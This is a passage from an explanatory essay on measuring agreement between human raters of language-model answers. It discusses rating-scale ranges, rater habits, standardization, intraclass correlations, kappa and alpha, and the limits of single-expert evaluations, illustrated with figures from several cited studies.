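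The hidden repeats are worth copying in any study because they show how much a rater's scores vary. When the same worker rated the same sentence twice on the slider, the scores differed by 14.0 points on average, and by 9.5 points among the workers who passed. Scores from two different workers differed by 28.9 points. If one rater gives 72 to one answer and 78 to another, that gap is smaller than the average difference between a worker's two ratings of the same sentence, so it may not reflect a difference in quality.

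### The range of numbers

A scale can also use a different range of numbers without having finer steps. Li and colleagues cite decades of psychometric research as evidence that the choice of scale can affect reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things rated. That research includes a 2000 study by Preston and Colman on the number of response categories. The review by Jo and colleagues reports mixed findings on whether more points help.

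Li and colleagues had 12 graduate students score the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six benchmarks and included summaries, chatbot answers and possibly toxic comments. The students used each scale in a separate session, about a week or more apart, and saw the items in a new random order each time. They could give fractional scores on every scale, so a student could express 74 out of 100 as 3.7 out of 5. The experiment therefore tested the effect of the scale's range, not of how finely a rater could divide it.

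Six language models rated the same items. The researchers calculated the reliability of the students' average score and its agreement with the models' average:

| Scale | Reliability of the student panel | Agreement with the model panel |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.840 |

Li and colleagues recommend 0 to 5, but the evidence for choosing it over 0 to 100 is weak. The two scales differ in agreement by 0.013, with no confidence interval. Only the 0 to 10 scale stands out, and it is hard to see why it should be less reliable than both a narrower scale and a wider one. Most of the drop seems to come from the six men on the panel, whose reliability was 0.836 on the 0 to 10 scale and about 0.90 on the other two. The six women's reliability barely changed between 0 to 5 and 0 to 10.

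The best range also varied by task. Of the six tasks, scoring summaries is the closest to rating faithfulness, because one of its criteria was factual consistency with a source text. The student panel scored summaries most reliably on the 0 to 100 scale, with a reliability of 0.963, but agreed most with the models on the 0 to 5 scale. For chatbot answers, the panel agreed most with the models on the 0 to 10 scale.

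The high reliabilities are for the average rating of 12 students. For a single student, the same figures imply reliabilities of about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63, so we can't assume that one expert's ratings have the panel's reliability of 0.95.

Scores from different scales are not interchangeable, even after conversion to percentages. Jo and colleagues had five language models rate 11,700 texts for political leaning, sentiment or toxicity on 16 versions of a scale. Changing a single feature, such as the number of points or whether the scale had negative values, moved the average score by about a tenth of the range and put about 20% of the texts in a different third of the scale. A detailed rubric did not make the scores more stable. People's scores may shift by more or less than the models' did, but these results are a reason not to carry a pass mark of 70% from one scale to another.

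### Rounding and endpoint habits

Raters use the same scale differently. This is usually hard to see in the data, because a rater who gives high scores may have received better answers. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, could rule out that explanation by studying a 2022 evaluation in which every annotator for a language pair first scored the same set of up to 100 translated sentences, in the same order, on a slider from 0 to 100.

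One of the 17 annotators for English to Japanese never gave a score below 52, although most of the others gave some below 25. Another gave mostly scores near the extremes and few in the middle. A third annotator scored almost every sentence in one of three narrow ranges, with 53 between 98 and 100, 31 between 66 and 69, and 14 between 31 and 34. Elsewhere in the data, an annotator scored all 100 sentences from 83 to 87.

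The annotator whose scores formed three clusters was following the marks on the slider. It had seven evenly spaced ticks, four of which had descriptions. The tick at 66.7, for instance, stood for "Most meaning preserved and few grammar mistakes". A 66 or a 67 from this person meant that description, and the one-point difference reflected only a small movement of the mouse. In earlier years the ticks were at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, and the scores of annotators with this habit clustered there.

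Some annotators treated the slider as a continuous line and used all of it, while others stayed close to its labeled marks. Knowles and Lo point out that both approaches were reasonable under the instructions. The evaluation then combined the scores as if they all came from one continuous scale. Annotators also tended to use the same range and the same clusters of scores in the rest of their work.

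Rounding to the tick marks makes a change of mind look larger. Most annotators who scored the same sentence twice had a median difference of 5 points or less, though the shared sets contained only five to seven such repeats. But for a person who uses only the tick marks, the smallest possible change is about 17 points, and some scores changed by 33.

How raters use the ends of the scale matters most for good answers. Suppose one expert gives 100 to any answer without a visible fault, and another never goes above 90 because they think nothing is perfect. A fully faithful answer will get 100 from the first and 90 from the second, and a reader may think the missing 10 points reflect an error, though neither expert found one.

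Besides using the scale differently, many annotators evidently disagreed about which translations were better, and adjusting the scale cannot fix that. The median rank correlation between pairs of English–Japanese annotators, which depends only on the order of their scores, was just 0.25. The lowest correlation, −0.10, was between the annotator who never scored below 52 and the one whose scores fell into three clusters. The highest was 0.69.

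### Standardizing by rater

The usual remedy for differences in habit is to convert each rater's scores to z-scores:

z = (score − rater's mean) ÷ rater's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the rater's scores spread around their mean. Suppose that two experts each score three answers:

| | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 60, 70, 80 | 70 | 8.2 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
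| Expert B | 20, 50, 80 | 50 | 24.5 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |

If both experts rated the same three answers, they agreed on the order of the answers and the relative distances between them. They differed only in leniency (a tendency to score higher than other raters) and in how much of the scale they used. Standardizing is an improvement in that case because it removes both differences.

If A rated a good system and B rated a poor one, standardizing each rater's scores removes the difference the study was meant to measure. Standardizing is also a mistake if the scores are shares of supported claims, because it can give the same number to an answer with 20% of its claims supported and an answer with 60% supported.

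Standardizing also removes the overall level of the scores. Every rater's z-scores average zero, so readers can use them to compare answers but not to judge whether any answer is good enough to use. A hospital can't tell from a z-score of 1.22 whether a system's answers are faithful.

Standardizing can also turn small differences into large ones. The annotator who used only the scores 83 to 87 had a standard deviation of about 0.8. A one-point difference in this person's scores, which may be six pixels on the screen, becomes about 1.3 standard deviations. Expert B's score would have to change by 32 points to have the same effect. If the annotator saw little difference between the translations, standardizing turns a judgment of "all about the same" into strong preferences. It also doesn't remove clusters or extremes, because shifting and stretching a set of scores doesn't change the shape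 of its distribution.

Higher agreement after standardizing is weak evidence that standardizing worked. In the slider experiment, it raised agreement between the workers who had passed the test from 0.128 to 0.169, barely above the 0.160 for unprocessed scores from the five buttons. With only two categories, it raised agreement among all workers, including careless ones, from 0.331 to 0.510, which was higher than the 0.475 for the standardized scores of those who had passed. Graham and colleagues therefore advise caution.

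Knowles and Lo recommend calculating each rater's mean and standard deviation from items that every rater has scored, so that differences between those figures come from the raters and not from the material. Standardizing each batch separately gives the same raw score a different value depending on what else was in the batch. For some raters, the rank correlation between raw and standardized scores fell as low as 0.76, when it should have been 1.

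The proportion of each rater's work taken up by a shared set depends on the size of the study. The typical English–Japanese annotator scored about 100 shared sentences and 800 others, so the shared set made up about a ninth of the work. In a study with 20 questions and a few experts, it is simpler to have every expert rate every answer.

### Anchored steps

Another approach is to fix the meaning of each step before anyone starts rating. Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, had 48 experts grade proofs that language models had written for 272 university mathematics problems. The experts could give only six scores:

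| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | Complete and correct |
| 0.9 | One small oversight, such as a missing edge case or a fact left unexplained |
| 0.75 | One small error that does not spread through the proof |
| 0.5 | Several small mistakes, or a medium one that affects later steps |
| 0.25 | Many mistakes, or a large early one that invalidates the rest |
| 0 | Completely wrong, or no proof |

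The steps are uneven on purpose. An oversight lowers the score by 0.1 and a small error lowers it by 0.25, because leaving something out of a proof is a lesser fault than getting something wrong. On a scale with six evenly spaced steps, an oversight would lower the score by 0.2.

Each problem also had its own version of the rubric, which language models drafted and the experts revised to match their own standards. For a problem about networks with n points, a proof that relied on n/2 but ignored the case of odd n would typically get 0.9. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements.

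The spacing between anchors is still a matter of judgment. Someone had to decide that a small error should be penalized two and a half times as heavily as an oversight, and a different group of mathematicians might have chosen another ratio. But readers can see and dispute that decision. With an unanchored slider, each rater makes it privately, and perhaps differently from one answer to the next.

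Anchors also give a pass mark a clear meaning. Gonzalez and colleagues report both the mean score and the percentage of proofs that scored 0.9 or more. The best model in the study, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, had a mean of 0.91 and a pass rate of 86.4%, which means the experts found nothing worse than a small oversight in 86.4% of its proofs. The mean is harder to interpret. It is close to the score for a small oversight, but a mixture of perfect proofs and a few failures could also produce it.

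The same method could work for faithfulness. A rubric for medical answers might give 0.9 for a slightly loose paraphrase, 0.75 for one harmless unsupported detail, and at most 0.25 for any unsupported claim about safety. The drug answer would score no more than 0.25, although the source supports 60% of its claims.

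## How agreement between raters is calculated

Two raters may score the same answer differently because one is generally more lenient, because they disagree about that particular answer, or because one misread a line. A reliability coefficient compares the variation from such causes with the variation from real differences between the answers.

### The parts of a score

Suppose that every rater scores every answer once. Each score is then a sum of four terms:

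score = overall mean + answer effect + rater effect + residual

The overall mean is the average of all the scores. The answer effect is how far above or below that mean an answer's average score would be if many raters judged it. The rater effect is the rater's leniency, and the residual is the difference between the actual score and the sum of the other three terms. If the overall mean is 60, the answer is 10 points better than average and the rater is 8 points more lenient than average, we expect a score of 78. If the rater gives 75, the residual is −3.

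The residual for a rater's score on an answer may reflect a considered opinion about that answer or a lapse of attention. Researchers can't tell these apart unless raters score some answers twice.

If the three effects are independent, their variances add up to the variance of the scores. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater is the answers' share of that total:

ICC for one rater = V(answers) ÷ [V(answers) + V(raters) + V(residual)]

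It is also the correlation we should expect between two scores for the same answer if we draw a new pair of raters at random for each answer, because the answer effect is then the only source of variation the two scores share.

Now suppose that a study averages the scores of k raters. The answer effect is the same in all k scores, so averaging leaves it alone. The rater effects and residuals differ from one rater to the next and partly cancel, which divides their variance by k:

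ICC for an average of k = V(answers) ÷ [V(answers) + (V(raters) + V(residual)) ÷ k]

Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, set out six versions of the coefficient, and researchers still use their labels. The first number in a label gives the design and the second gives the number of raters averaged:

| Label | Who rates the answers | What counts as error |
|---|---|---|
| ICC(1,1) | Different raters for each answer | Leniency and residual, which this design can't separate |
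| ICC(2,1) | The same raters for every answer, as a sample of possible raters | Leniency and residual |
| ICC(3,1) | The same raters for every answer, as the only raters of interest | Residual only |

ICC(2,4) is therefore the second version for an average of four raters.

### Absolute agreement and consistency

ICC(2,1) measures absolute agreement, or whether raters give the same number. ICC(3,1) measures consistency, or whether their scores rise and fall together. The two can be far apart:

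| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| Rater B | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 50 |

Rater A always scores exactly 20 points higher than the other rater, so the residuals are all zero and consistency is 1.0. Absolute agreement also takes into account the variance between the raters' means. The five answers have average scores of 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40, with a variance of 250. The raters' means are 70 and 50, with a variance of 200. Absolute agreement for a single rater is therefore 250 ÷ (250 + 200), or 0.56.

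Consistency is the right measure if every rater scores every answer and the study only compares the answers with one another, since A and B put them in the same order. Absolute agreement matters if the scores have to meet a fixed standard. With a pass mark of 60, A would pass four of the five answers and B two. Absolute agreement also matters if different raters score different systems, because a lenient rater can make a system look better than it is.

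Consistency is a stricter measure than ordinary correlation. In the earlier example of standardizing, one expert scored three answers 60, 70 and 80, and the other scored them 20, 50 and 80. Their correlation is 1, but their consistency is 0.60 because the second expert's scores are spread three times as widely.

### Adding raters

Rearranging the formula for an average of k raters gives the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of an average from the reliability r of a single rater:

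reliability of an average of k = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

For raters A and B, it gives 2 × 0.56 ÷ 1.56, or about 0.71. Other values show how quickly averaging helps:

| One rater | Two raters | Three raters | Five raters | Ten raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The formula also gives a single rater's reliability from a panel's. In the grading-scale experiment, the panel of 12 students had a reliability of 0.957 on the 0 to 5 scale, which corresponds to about 0.65 for a single student.

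The prediction assumes that the extra raters are like the ones already in the study and that their errors are independent. If all the raters reward long answers, their errors don't cancel. The calculation then counts this shared preference as a real difference between the answers, which raises the reliability coefficient. A high coefficient therefore doesn't show that the raters are measuring the right thing.

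### The error in points

A reliability of 0.60 doesn't tell a reader how far off a score of 70 might be. The standard error of measurement does, because it is in the units of the scale:

standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability)

The standard error of a single score is the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by √(1 − reliability). If single scores on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.60, the standard error is 15 × √0.40, or about 9.5 points. If the errors are roughly normal, about 95% of scores fall within 19 points of the average that many raters would give. An answer whose average would be 70 could get a score as low as 51 or as high as 89 from one rater.

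The difference between two answers' scores includes the error in both. If different raters scored them, the standard error of the difference is 9.5 × √2, or about 13 points, so even a gap of 25 points could be due to chance. If the same rater scored both, that person's leniency cancels out, and the calculation should use the consistency coefficient instead. Averaging four raters' scores halves the standard error of a score to about 4.7 points.

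The standard error also helps explain why reliability can differ between studies with equally careful raters. In the example above, the total variance of 225 is made up of 135 from the answers and 90 from error. Suppose the same raters then score answers that are nearly all equally good, with a variance of only 10. Reliability falls to 10 ÷ 100, or 0.10, because the answers differ less, but the standard error is still 9.5 points because the raters are as precise as before.

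### Kappa and alpha

The ICC needs numerical scores. For categories such as "faithful" and "unfaithful", the simplest measure is the percentage of answers on which two raters agree, but raters who guess will agree on some answers too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often raters would agree if each assigned categories at random, using each category as often as they actually did. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026), two language models labeled whether each of 60 patterns was present in forecasters' written reasoning. The models agreed on 82% of the labels, but kappa was 0.56, which implies a chance agreement of about 59%.

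For ordered categories, researchers use weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more than small ones. The earlier study of clinical-trial rules used it with squared distances as the weights, which usually gives a result very close to ICC(2,1).

Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

For numerical scores, disagreement is the average squared difference between two scores. Observed disagreement uses pairs of scores for the same answer, and expected disagreement uses pairs drawn at random from the whole study. Alpha is 1 if raters always give an answer the same score. It is 0 if two scores for the same answer differ, on average, as much as two random scores, and negative if they differ more. Alpha works with any number of raters, with missing scores and with several types of scale.

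### Ten readers and fourteen books

*Reading Between the Chapters* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) reports most of these coefficients for a single set of scores, given to answers about novels. It introduces CrossChapterQA, a set of 1,853 questions about 14 out-of-copyright books. Each question requires combining at least two distant parts of a book. One is about which cough recurs in *Black Beauty* and what it comes to mean, and a system has to find three chapters to answer it.

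The human evaluation covered 191 questions that an early version of the team's retrieval system had answered incorrectly, according to an automatic judge. Ten paid annotators scored the final version's answers. Six were readers who knew the books well. They were split into two pools of three, one covering six books and the other eight, and each reader independently scored every answer about their pool's books. The other four annotators, from a university English department, discussed all 191 answers as a panel and gave each one joint score. Every answer therefore received four scores, for a total of 764.

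Annotators scored each answer from 1 to 10. They split the question into parts and marked each part correct, partly correct, missing or wrong. An answer could score at most 2 + 8 × (parts answered ÷ parts asked), so one that covered one part of two could get at most 6. Annotators then deducted points for faults, such as 1.0 for a wrong part and 0.3 for an invented detail.

Despite these rules, the two most lenient pool members averaged 7.7 and the panel averaged 4.7. The coefficients were:

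| | One score | Mean of four |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute agreement | ICC(2,1) = 0.29 | ICC(2,4) = 0.62 |
| Consistency | ICC(3,1) = 0.46 | ICC(3,4) = 0.77 |

We can calculate from the first column that differences between answers made up 29% of the variation in scores, differences in raters' leniency about 37%, and the residual about 34%. You could therefore predict a score better from who gave it than from which answer it was for.

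Alpha was lower still, at 0.22. It ignores which rater gave which score, so it can't take into account that the same lenient raters scored every answer.

Sumit and colleagues conclude that the annotators ranked the answers alike and differed mainly in how much they deducted. The comparisons between pairs only partly support this:

| Pair | Rank correlation | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Third pool member and panel | 0.79 | 0.64 |
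| First lenient member and panel | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Second lenient member and panel | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| The two lenient members | 0.31 | 0.28 |

The lenient members' correlations with the panel are much higher than their kappas, as we would expect if they differed from it mostly in how high they scored. The two lenient members gave similarly high scores, but the rank correlation between them was only 0.31. Leniency can't explain such a low correlation, which shows that they disagreed about which answers were better.

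The two lenient pool members could also be generous to complete failures. One question asked why *Persuasion* dismisses a character so harshly before a certain event, and the system explained a different dismissal. The third pool member and the panel gave this answer 1.0, the lowest possible score, while the two lenient members gave it 6.25 and 7.5.

The choice of rater also affects how good the system appears. The four scores averaged at least 7, the rubric's threshold for "good", for 37% of the answers. Only 20% of the answers reached that threshold on the panel's scores alone.

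The study's design makes the coefficients hard to interpret exactly. The pools covered different books, so each "pool member" in the calculation is two people, one for six books and another for the other eight. If one pool was more lenient, that leniency counts as a real difference between the answers about the two sets of books. Separate coefficients for each pool would avoid this. The panel also counts as one rater, although four people who discuss an answer will probably give a steadier score than one person working alone. The figure of 0.29 is therefore an average over unlike raters, and some of them may be much more reliable than that.

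### When nearly every answer scores high

Suppose that two raters mark 100 answers as faithful or unfaithful:

| | B: faithful | B: unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| A: faithful | 94 | 3 |
| A: unfaithful | 3 | 0 |

The two raters agree on 94 of 100 answers. Each calls 97% of the answers faithful, so chance agreement is 0.97² + 0.03², or 0.9418. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.9418) ÷ (1 − 0.9418), or about −0.03, which is slightly worse than chance.

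If the raters had agreed on 47 faithful and 47 unfaithful answers, with the same six disagreements, kappa would be 0.88. The low value does reflect a real lack of agreement about which answers are unfaithful. Each rater marked three answers as unfaithful, and the other rater marked those three as faithful. Their scores are therefore no evidence that either rater can identify an unfaithful answer. They are good evidence that both raters consider nearly all the answers faithful, which may be enough for the study's purpose.

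Kappa is also very unstable in this situation. If both raters had marked just one of those 94 unfaithful, they would still agree on 94 answers, but kappa would rise to 0.22.

This happened to faithfulness ratings in a working RAG system. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, studied a system that answers questions from the roughly 240,000 articles of the Danish National Encyclopedia. Three annotators independently scored 100 answers from 1 to 5:

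| Criterion | Mean score | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.78 | 0.01 |
| Answer relevance | 4.18 | 0.50 |
| Quality of the retrieved sources | 4.21 | 0.60 |

The same people agreed moderately well on the other two criteria, so general carelessness is an unlikely explanation. An alpha of 0.01 means that the annotators disagreed about which answers deserved less than a 5. With scores so close to the ceiling, a few such disagreements are enough to bring alpha down to zero. Hussain and Nielbo attribute the low alpha to the ceiling and not to real disagreement, arguing that even perfectly consistent annotators would get an alpha near 0 if nearly every answer received the same score. This is wrong, because if the annotators always matched each other's scores, observed disagreement would be zero and alpha would be 1, as long as scores varied between answers. If every score in the study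 were identical, alpha would be 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

The annotators' average faithfulness scores still had a rank correlation of 0.59 with an automatic judge's scores, which noise alone would be very unlikely to produce. Differences in leniency could explain both the low alpha and this correlation, because they lower alpha without changing how the average scores rank the answers. A consistency coefficient would show whether leniency is the explanation.

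Either way, the ratings support the claim that the system's answers are mostly faithful. They are much weaker evidence about which version of the system is most faithful. On real users' questions, the automatic judge's mean faithfulness scores for five retrieval methods ranged only from 4.76 to 4.87, and the annotators saw 20 answers from each method.

### Financial analysis and medical advice

Mohsin (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP*, had five experts score 1,050 answers about the annual reports of seven large technology companies. Five models had answered the same ten questions about each report. The experts scored the answers from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and their agreement was close to zero. For relevance, alpha ranged from 0.008 to 0.125 depending on the model, and ICC(2,1) ranged from 0.003 to 0.119. Some coefficients for clarity and completeness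 were negative.

Two medical studies that used a scale of 1 to 5 report much higher agreement. In *Toward safer digital sexual health communication* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two specialists scored 180 answers about sexually transmitted infections on six criteria. In *Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), three specialists scored 120 answers about a rare disease of the optic nerves and spinal cord on five criteria.

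| Subject | Raters | Answers | ICC(2,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports, relevance only | 5 | 1,050 | 0.003 to 0.119 |
| Sexually transmitted infections | 2 | 180 | 0.79 to 0.95 |
| Rare nerve disease | 3 | 120 | 0.535 to 0.759 |

The financial experts gave GPT-4 almost identical average relevance scores, between 4.05 and 4.14, but their ICC for those scores was only 0.110. They disagreed about individual answers, and differences in leniency don't explain that.

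The questions probably contributed to the disagreement. Several called for an opinion, such as which business strategy suited the company best, and one read, "Do your operational problems as not explicitly defined?" Experts who interpret that question differently may disagree on whether an answer is relevant to it. The specialists in the infection study, by contrast, had a written description of each score and a list of reference points for each question, drawn from official treatment guidelines.

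Mohsin computed agreement separately for each model, whereas the medical studies pooled the answers from all their models. With pooling, any difference in quality between the models adds to the variance of the answers and raises the coefficients.

The financial ratings can still be useful for comparing models, even though agreement on individual answers was near zero. Residuals tend to cancel when a rater's scores are averaged over many answers, so raters can agree more closely about models. All five experts gave GPT-4 a higher average for relevance than DeepSeek. They disagreed on the best model, with three putting Gemini first and two putting GPT-4 first.

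The three specialists in the nerve-disease study worked at the same hospital, trained together on the same manual, and had helped to choose the questions. Any habits they share will raise the ICC, and specialists from elsewhere might agree with them less. In the infection study, weighted kappa had the same range as the ICC, 0.79 to 0.95, but it doesn't independently confirm the agreement because the two coefficients are calculated in nearly the same way.

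The infection study also shows that agreement can be high even when scores cluster at the top of the scale. The median safety score was 5 for all three models, yet the two specialists' ICC for safety was 0.90. They gave the same score 96% of the time and mostly agreed on which answers fell short.

Zhang and colleagues asked each model every question twice and also calculated an ICC between the scores of the first and second answers. This ICC ranged from −0.05 to 0.68. Ceiling effects and real differences between a model's two answers could both lower it, and the study's data don't distinguish between them. An expert panel can therefore score an answer very reliably without its score predicting how the model will answer the same question next time.

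### Single and averaged coefficients

Many studies report an ICC for the average of their raters, sometimes without the one for a single rater. The averaged figure is nearly always higher. In the nerve-disease study, which gives both, the difference comes entirely from the Spearman–Brown formula with k = 3:

| Criterion | One specialist | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.759 | 0.904 |
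| Safety | 0.678 | 0.863 |
| Accuracy | 0.640 | 0.842 |
| Readability | 0.576 | 0.803 |
| Humanity | 0.535 | 0.775 |

The averaged figure is the right one for conclusions based on average scores, as most of that study's are, but it reveals little about how closely the specialists agreed with one another. The infection study classes an ICC below 0.50 as poor, 0.50 to 0.75 as moderate, 0.75 to 0.90 as good, and above 0.90 as excellent. By these labels, the reliability of a single specialist's scores is moderate on four of the five criteria, while that of the average scores is good or excellent on all five.

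Li, Hu and colleagues use a more lenient standard, which counts any average above 0.75 as excellent. They also state that all the averages exceed 0.85, but only those for completeness and safety do.

If the ICC for a single rater is above zero, the ICC for the average of enough raters can reach any label. The highest relevance ICC in the financial study was 0.119. Averaging the ratings of 23 such experts would raise it to "good", although the individual experts would agree with each other no more than before.

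Reporting only the averaged figure can mislead readers who compare groups of different sizes. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five doctors and ten laypeople rated 90 model answers to medical questions from an online forum. The averaged ICC was 0.49 for the doctors and 0.50 for the laypeople, and the paper describes the reliability of both groups as moderate and similar. Running the Spearman–Brown formula backward gives a reliability of about 0.16 for one doctor and 0.09 for one layperson, so it took twice as many laypeople to reach about the same averaged reliability.

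Even this comparison is uncertain. The paper's 95% confidence intervals, converted in the same way, overlap (0.11 to 0.22 for a doctor and 0.06 to 0.13 for a layperson). The groups also rated different qualities. The doctors judged medical accuracy and potential harm, among other things, while the laypeople judged whether an answer was easy to understand, trustworthy and practical to follow.

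## What one expert's scores can and cannot show

A study with only one rater can't report an ICC, a kappa or an alpha, because these compare different people's scores for the same answers. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) reports that most researchers settle for one to five raters per item. A single rater may still be a careful specialist, but that person's scores support some conclusions much better than others.

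### Leniency and quality in one average

Suppose that one expert rates the faithfulness of 50 answers from a system, and the scores average 72%. Three premises imply that this average is less certain than it looks:

1. Experts differ in leniency. On CrossChapterQA's scale of 1 to 10, for example, the most lenient raters averaged 3 points more than the panel.
2. A single expert adds the same leniency to every score. A system that deserves 62, rated by an expert who is 10 points too lenient, produces the same 50 scores as a system that deserves 82, rated by an expert who is 10 points too strict.
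3. The usual confidence interval depends on how widely the scores spread around their own average. Adding 10 points to every score doesn't change that spread, so the interval can't reflect leniency.

The interval is therefore too narrow, and nobody can work out from this expert's scores how much wider it should be. It is the right interval only for estimating the average score the same expert would give to more answers of the same kind.

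For a similar reason, the reliability of the scores cannot be estimated. With one score per answer, there is no way to separate real differences between the answers from the expert's personal opinions and lapses of attention.

### The size of the hidden error

The usual standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of their number. If the 50 scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, it is 20 ÷ √50, or 2.8 points. Now suppose that leniency varies between experts with a standard deviation of 10 points. The two sources of error are independent, so their variances add:

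real standard error = √(2.8² + 10²) = 10.4

The average score is 72, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 66 to 78. The real interval runs from about 52 to 92, so the system could be poor or excellent.

Having the same expert score more answers barely helps:

| Answers scored by one expert | Usual standard error | Real standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.8 | 10.4 |
| 200 | 1.4 | 10.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 10.0 |

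If five experts instead split the original 50 answers, scoring ten each, the real standard error would fall to 5.3 points because differences in their leniency would partly cancel.

The 10-point variation in leniency is an assumption. If leniency varied by only 3 points, the real standard error for 50 answers would be 4.1. Researchers with only one rater have to take the variation in leniency from a study with several raters, and hope that their own expert and rubric are similar.

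A milder version of the mistake affects studies with many raters if the analysis ignores that each person rated many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured it by simulation. They began with 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had all labeled for safety. From these labels they simulated two models, one that matched the human labels and one with 30% of its responses changed at random. They then drew many smaller studies from the data in two ways. One method used the same raters for every conversation in a study. The other drew raters anew for each conversation, ignoring any habits a rater carries from one conversation to the next.

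With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for the difference in the two models' accuracy was 0.045 when the simulation kept each rater's ratings together and 0.019 when it didn't. On a second dataset, in which the same group of people had labeled all 20 social media comments in a batch, keeping the batches together raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500. An analysis can make this kind of correction only when it has several raters to compare, because one rater's scores give no information about how raters differ.

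Individual scores are also less reliable because nothing averages out the expert's lapses and personal opinions. In the grading-scale experiment, one student's scores on the 0 to 100 scale had a reliability of about 0.63, so more than a third of the variation did not come from the quality of the items.

### Comparing two systems under one expert

An expert's leniency or strictness matters much less when the same expert rates two systems. An expert who is 10 points too lenient adds 10 points to both averages, so the difference between them stays the same. One expert's scores are therefore better evidence of which system is better than of how good either one is.

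The cancellation fails if the expert is more lenient toward one system than the other. An expert who likes long answers or dislikes bullet points will give higher scores to the system whose style they prefer. Suppose the difference between the two systems' scores has a standard deviation of 20 points across 50 questions, so the usual standard error of the mean difference is again 2.8. If experts' preference for one system's style over the other's has a standard deviation of 5 points, the real standard error is √(2.8² + 5²), or 5.7. A 6-point lead looks convincing with a standard error of 2.8, but with a standard error of 5.7 it could easily reflect one person's taste.

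Professional translators' ratings give an idea of how often experts disagree about systems. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, had three translators mark the errors in every system's translation of each document. A formula then turned the errors into scores. To compare how two translators ranked the systems, the researchers used Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs that both put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders:

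| | English to German (15 systems) | English to Chinese (13 systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking from a single document | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Ranking from all documents both had rated | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.85 means that two translators agreed on which of two systems was better more than 90% of the time, and a tau of 0.69 means about 85%. One translator's ranking over many documents was a fairly good guide to another's, and much better than a ranking from one document. The pairs of English–Chinese translators agreed more closely, perhaps because they had more documents in common, about 90. But many of the systems were so far apart in quality that almost any study would have separated them. The disagreements were probably concentrated among systems of similar quality, which are the ones researchers most need an evaluation to compare.

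The pilot study in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) relies on the same cancellation, with a language model as the fixed judge. Two human raters, one of them a professional annotation team, labeled 90 items and agreed only weakly, with a kappa of about 0.2. The study's main rankings of systems nevertheless held up under three different judges, apart from some ties. The study concludes that its method currently supports only comparisons made under a fixed judge. However, language models agreed with one another much more than with either human, so they may share preferences. Changing the model is therefore an easier test of a ranking than changing the human expert.

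### One specialist or several amateurs

One specialist can be a better judge than several amateurs, because averaging only reduces errors that differ between raters. Suppose that amateurs can't recognize a certain kind of false claim, so they all score a system 15 points too high, and that their leniency otherwise varies by 10 points. If ten of them score the same 50 answers, their average will typically be off by about 15.5 points, compared with 10.4 for one specialist who recognizes those claims. If the amateurs' shared error is only 5 points, their average will be off by about 6, making it more accurate than the specialist's.

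The survey in *Credible Without Credit* (Peskoff and Stewart, 2023) found conditions in which raters could make the same large error. Ten experts rated answers from two early chatbots. They gave the answers an average of 4.5 out of 5 for coherence but put 38 of the 200 in the two lowest categories for accuracy. A toxicologist noticed that one answer listed the causes of the wrong type of acidosis. It would have read as smoothly as the accurate answers to someone without that training.

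Still, specialists don't all agree. The linguist in the survey considered one answer invalid but added that some linguists would accept it. Choosing a specialist makes a shared blind spot less likely, but it doesn't show how much another specialist's scores would differ.

A second competent rater may make the same mistake as the first. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five language models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in a version that left out what the question was about. Two of the researchers marked the replies. They agreed closely on the 120 factual replies that both had marked for correctness (kappa 0.853). Their rubric counted a reply that only asked for the missing information as declining to answer, but an audit found that both raters had been marking such replies as incorrect, including all 19 that they had both seen. The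 team corrected 247 labels, of which 238 were for replies to the incomplete questions, about a third of all replies to those questions. The high kappa did not reveal the problem because both raters had made the same error.

### When the rubric does most of the work

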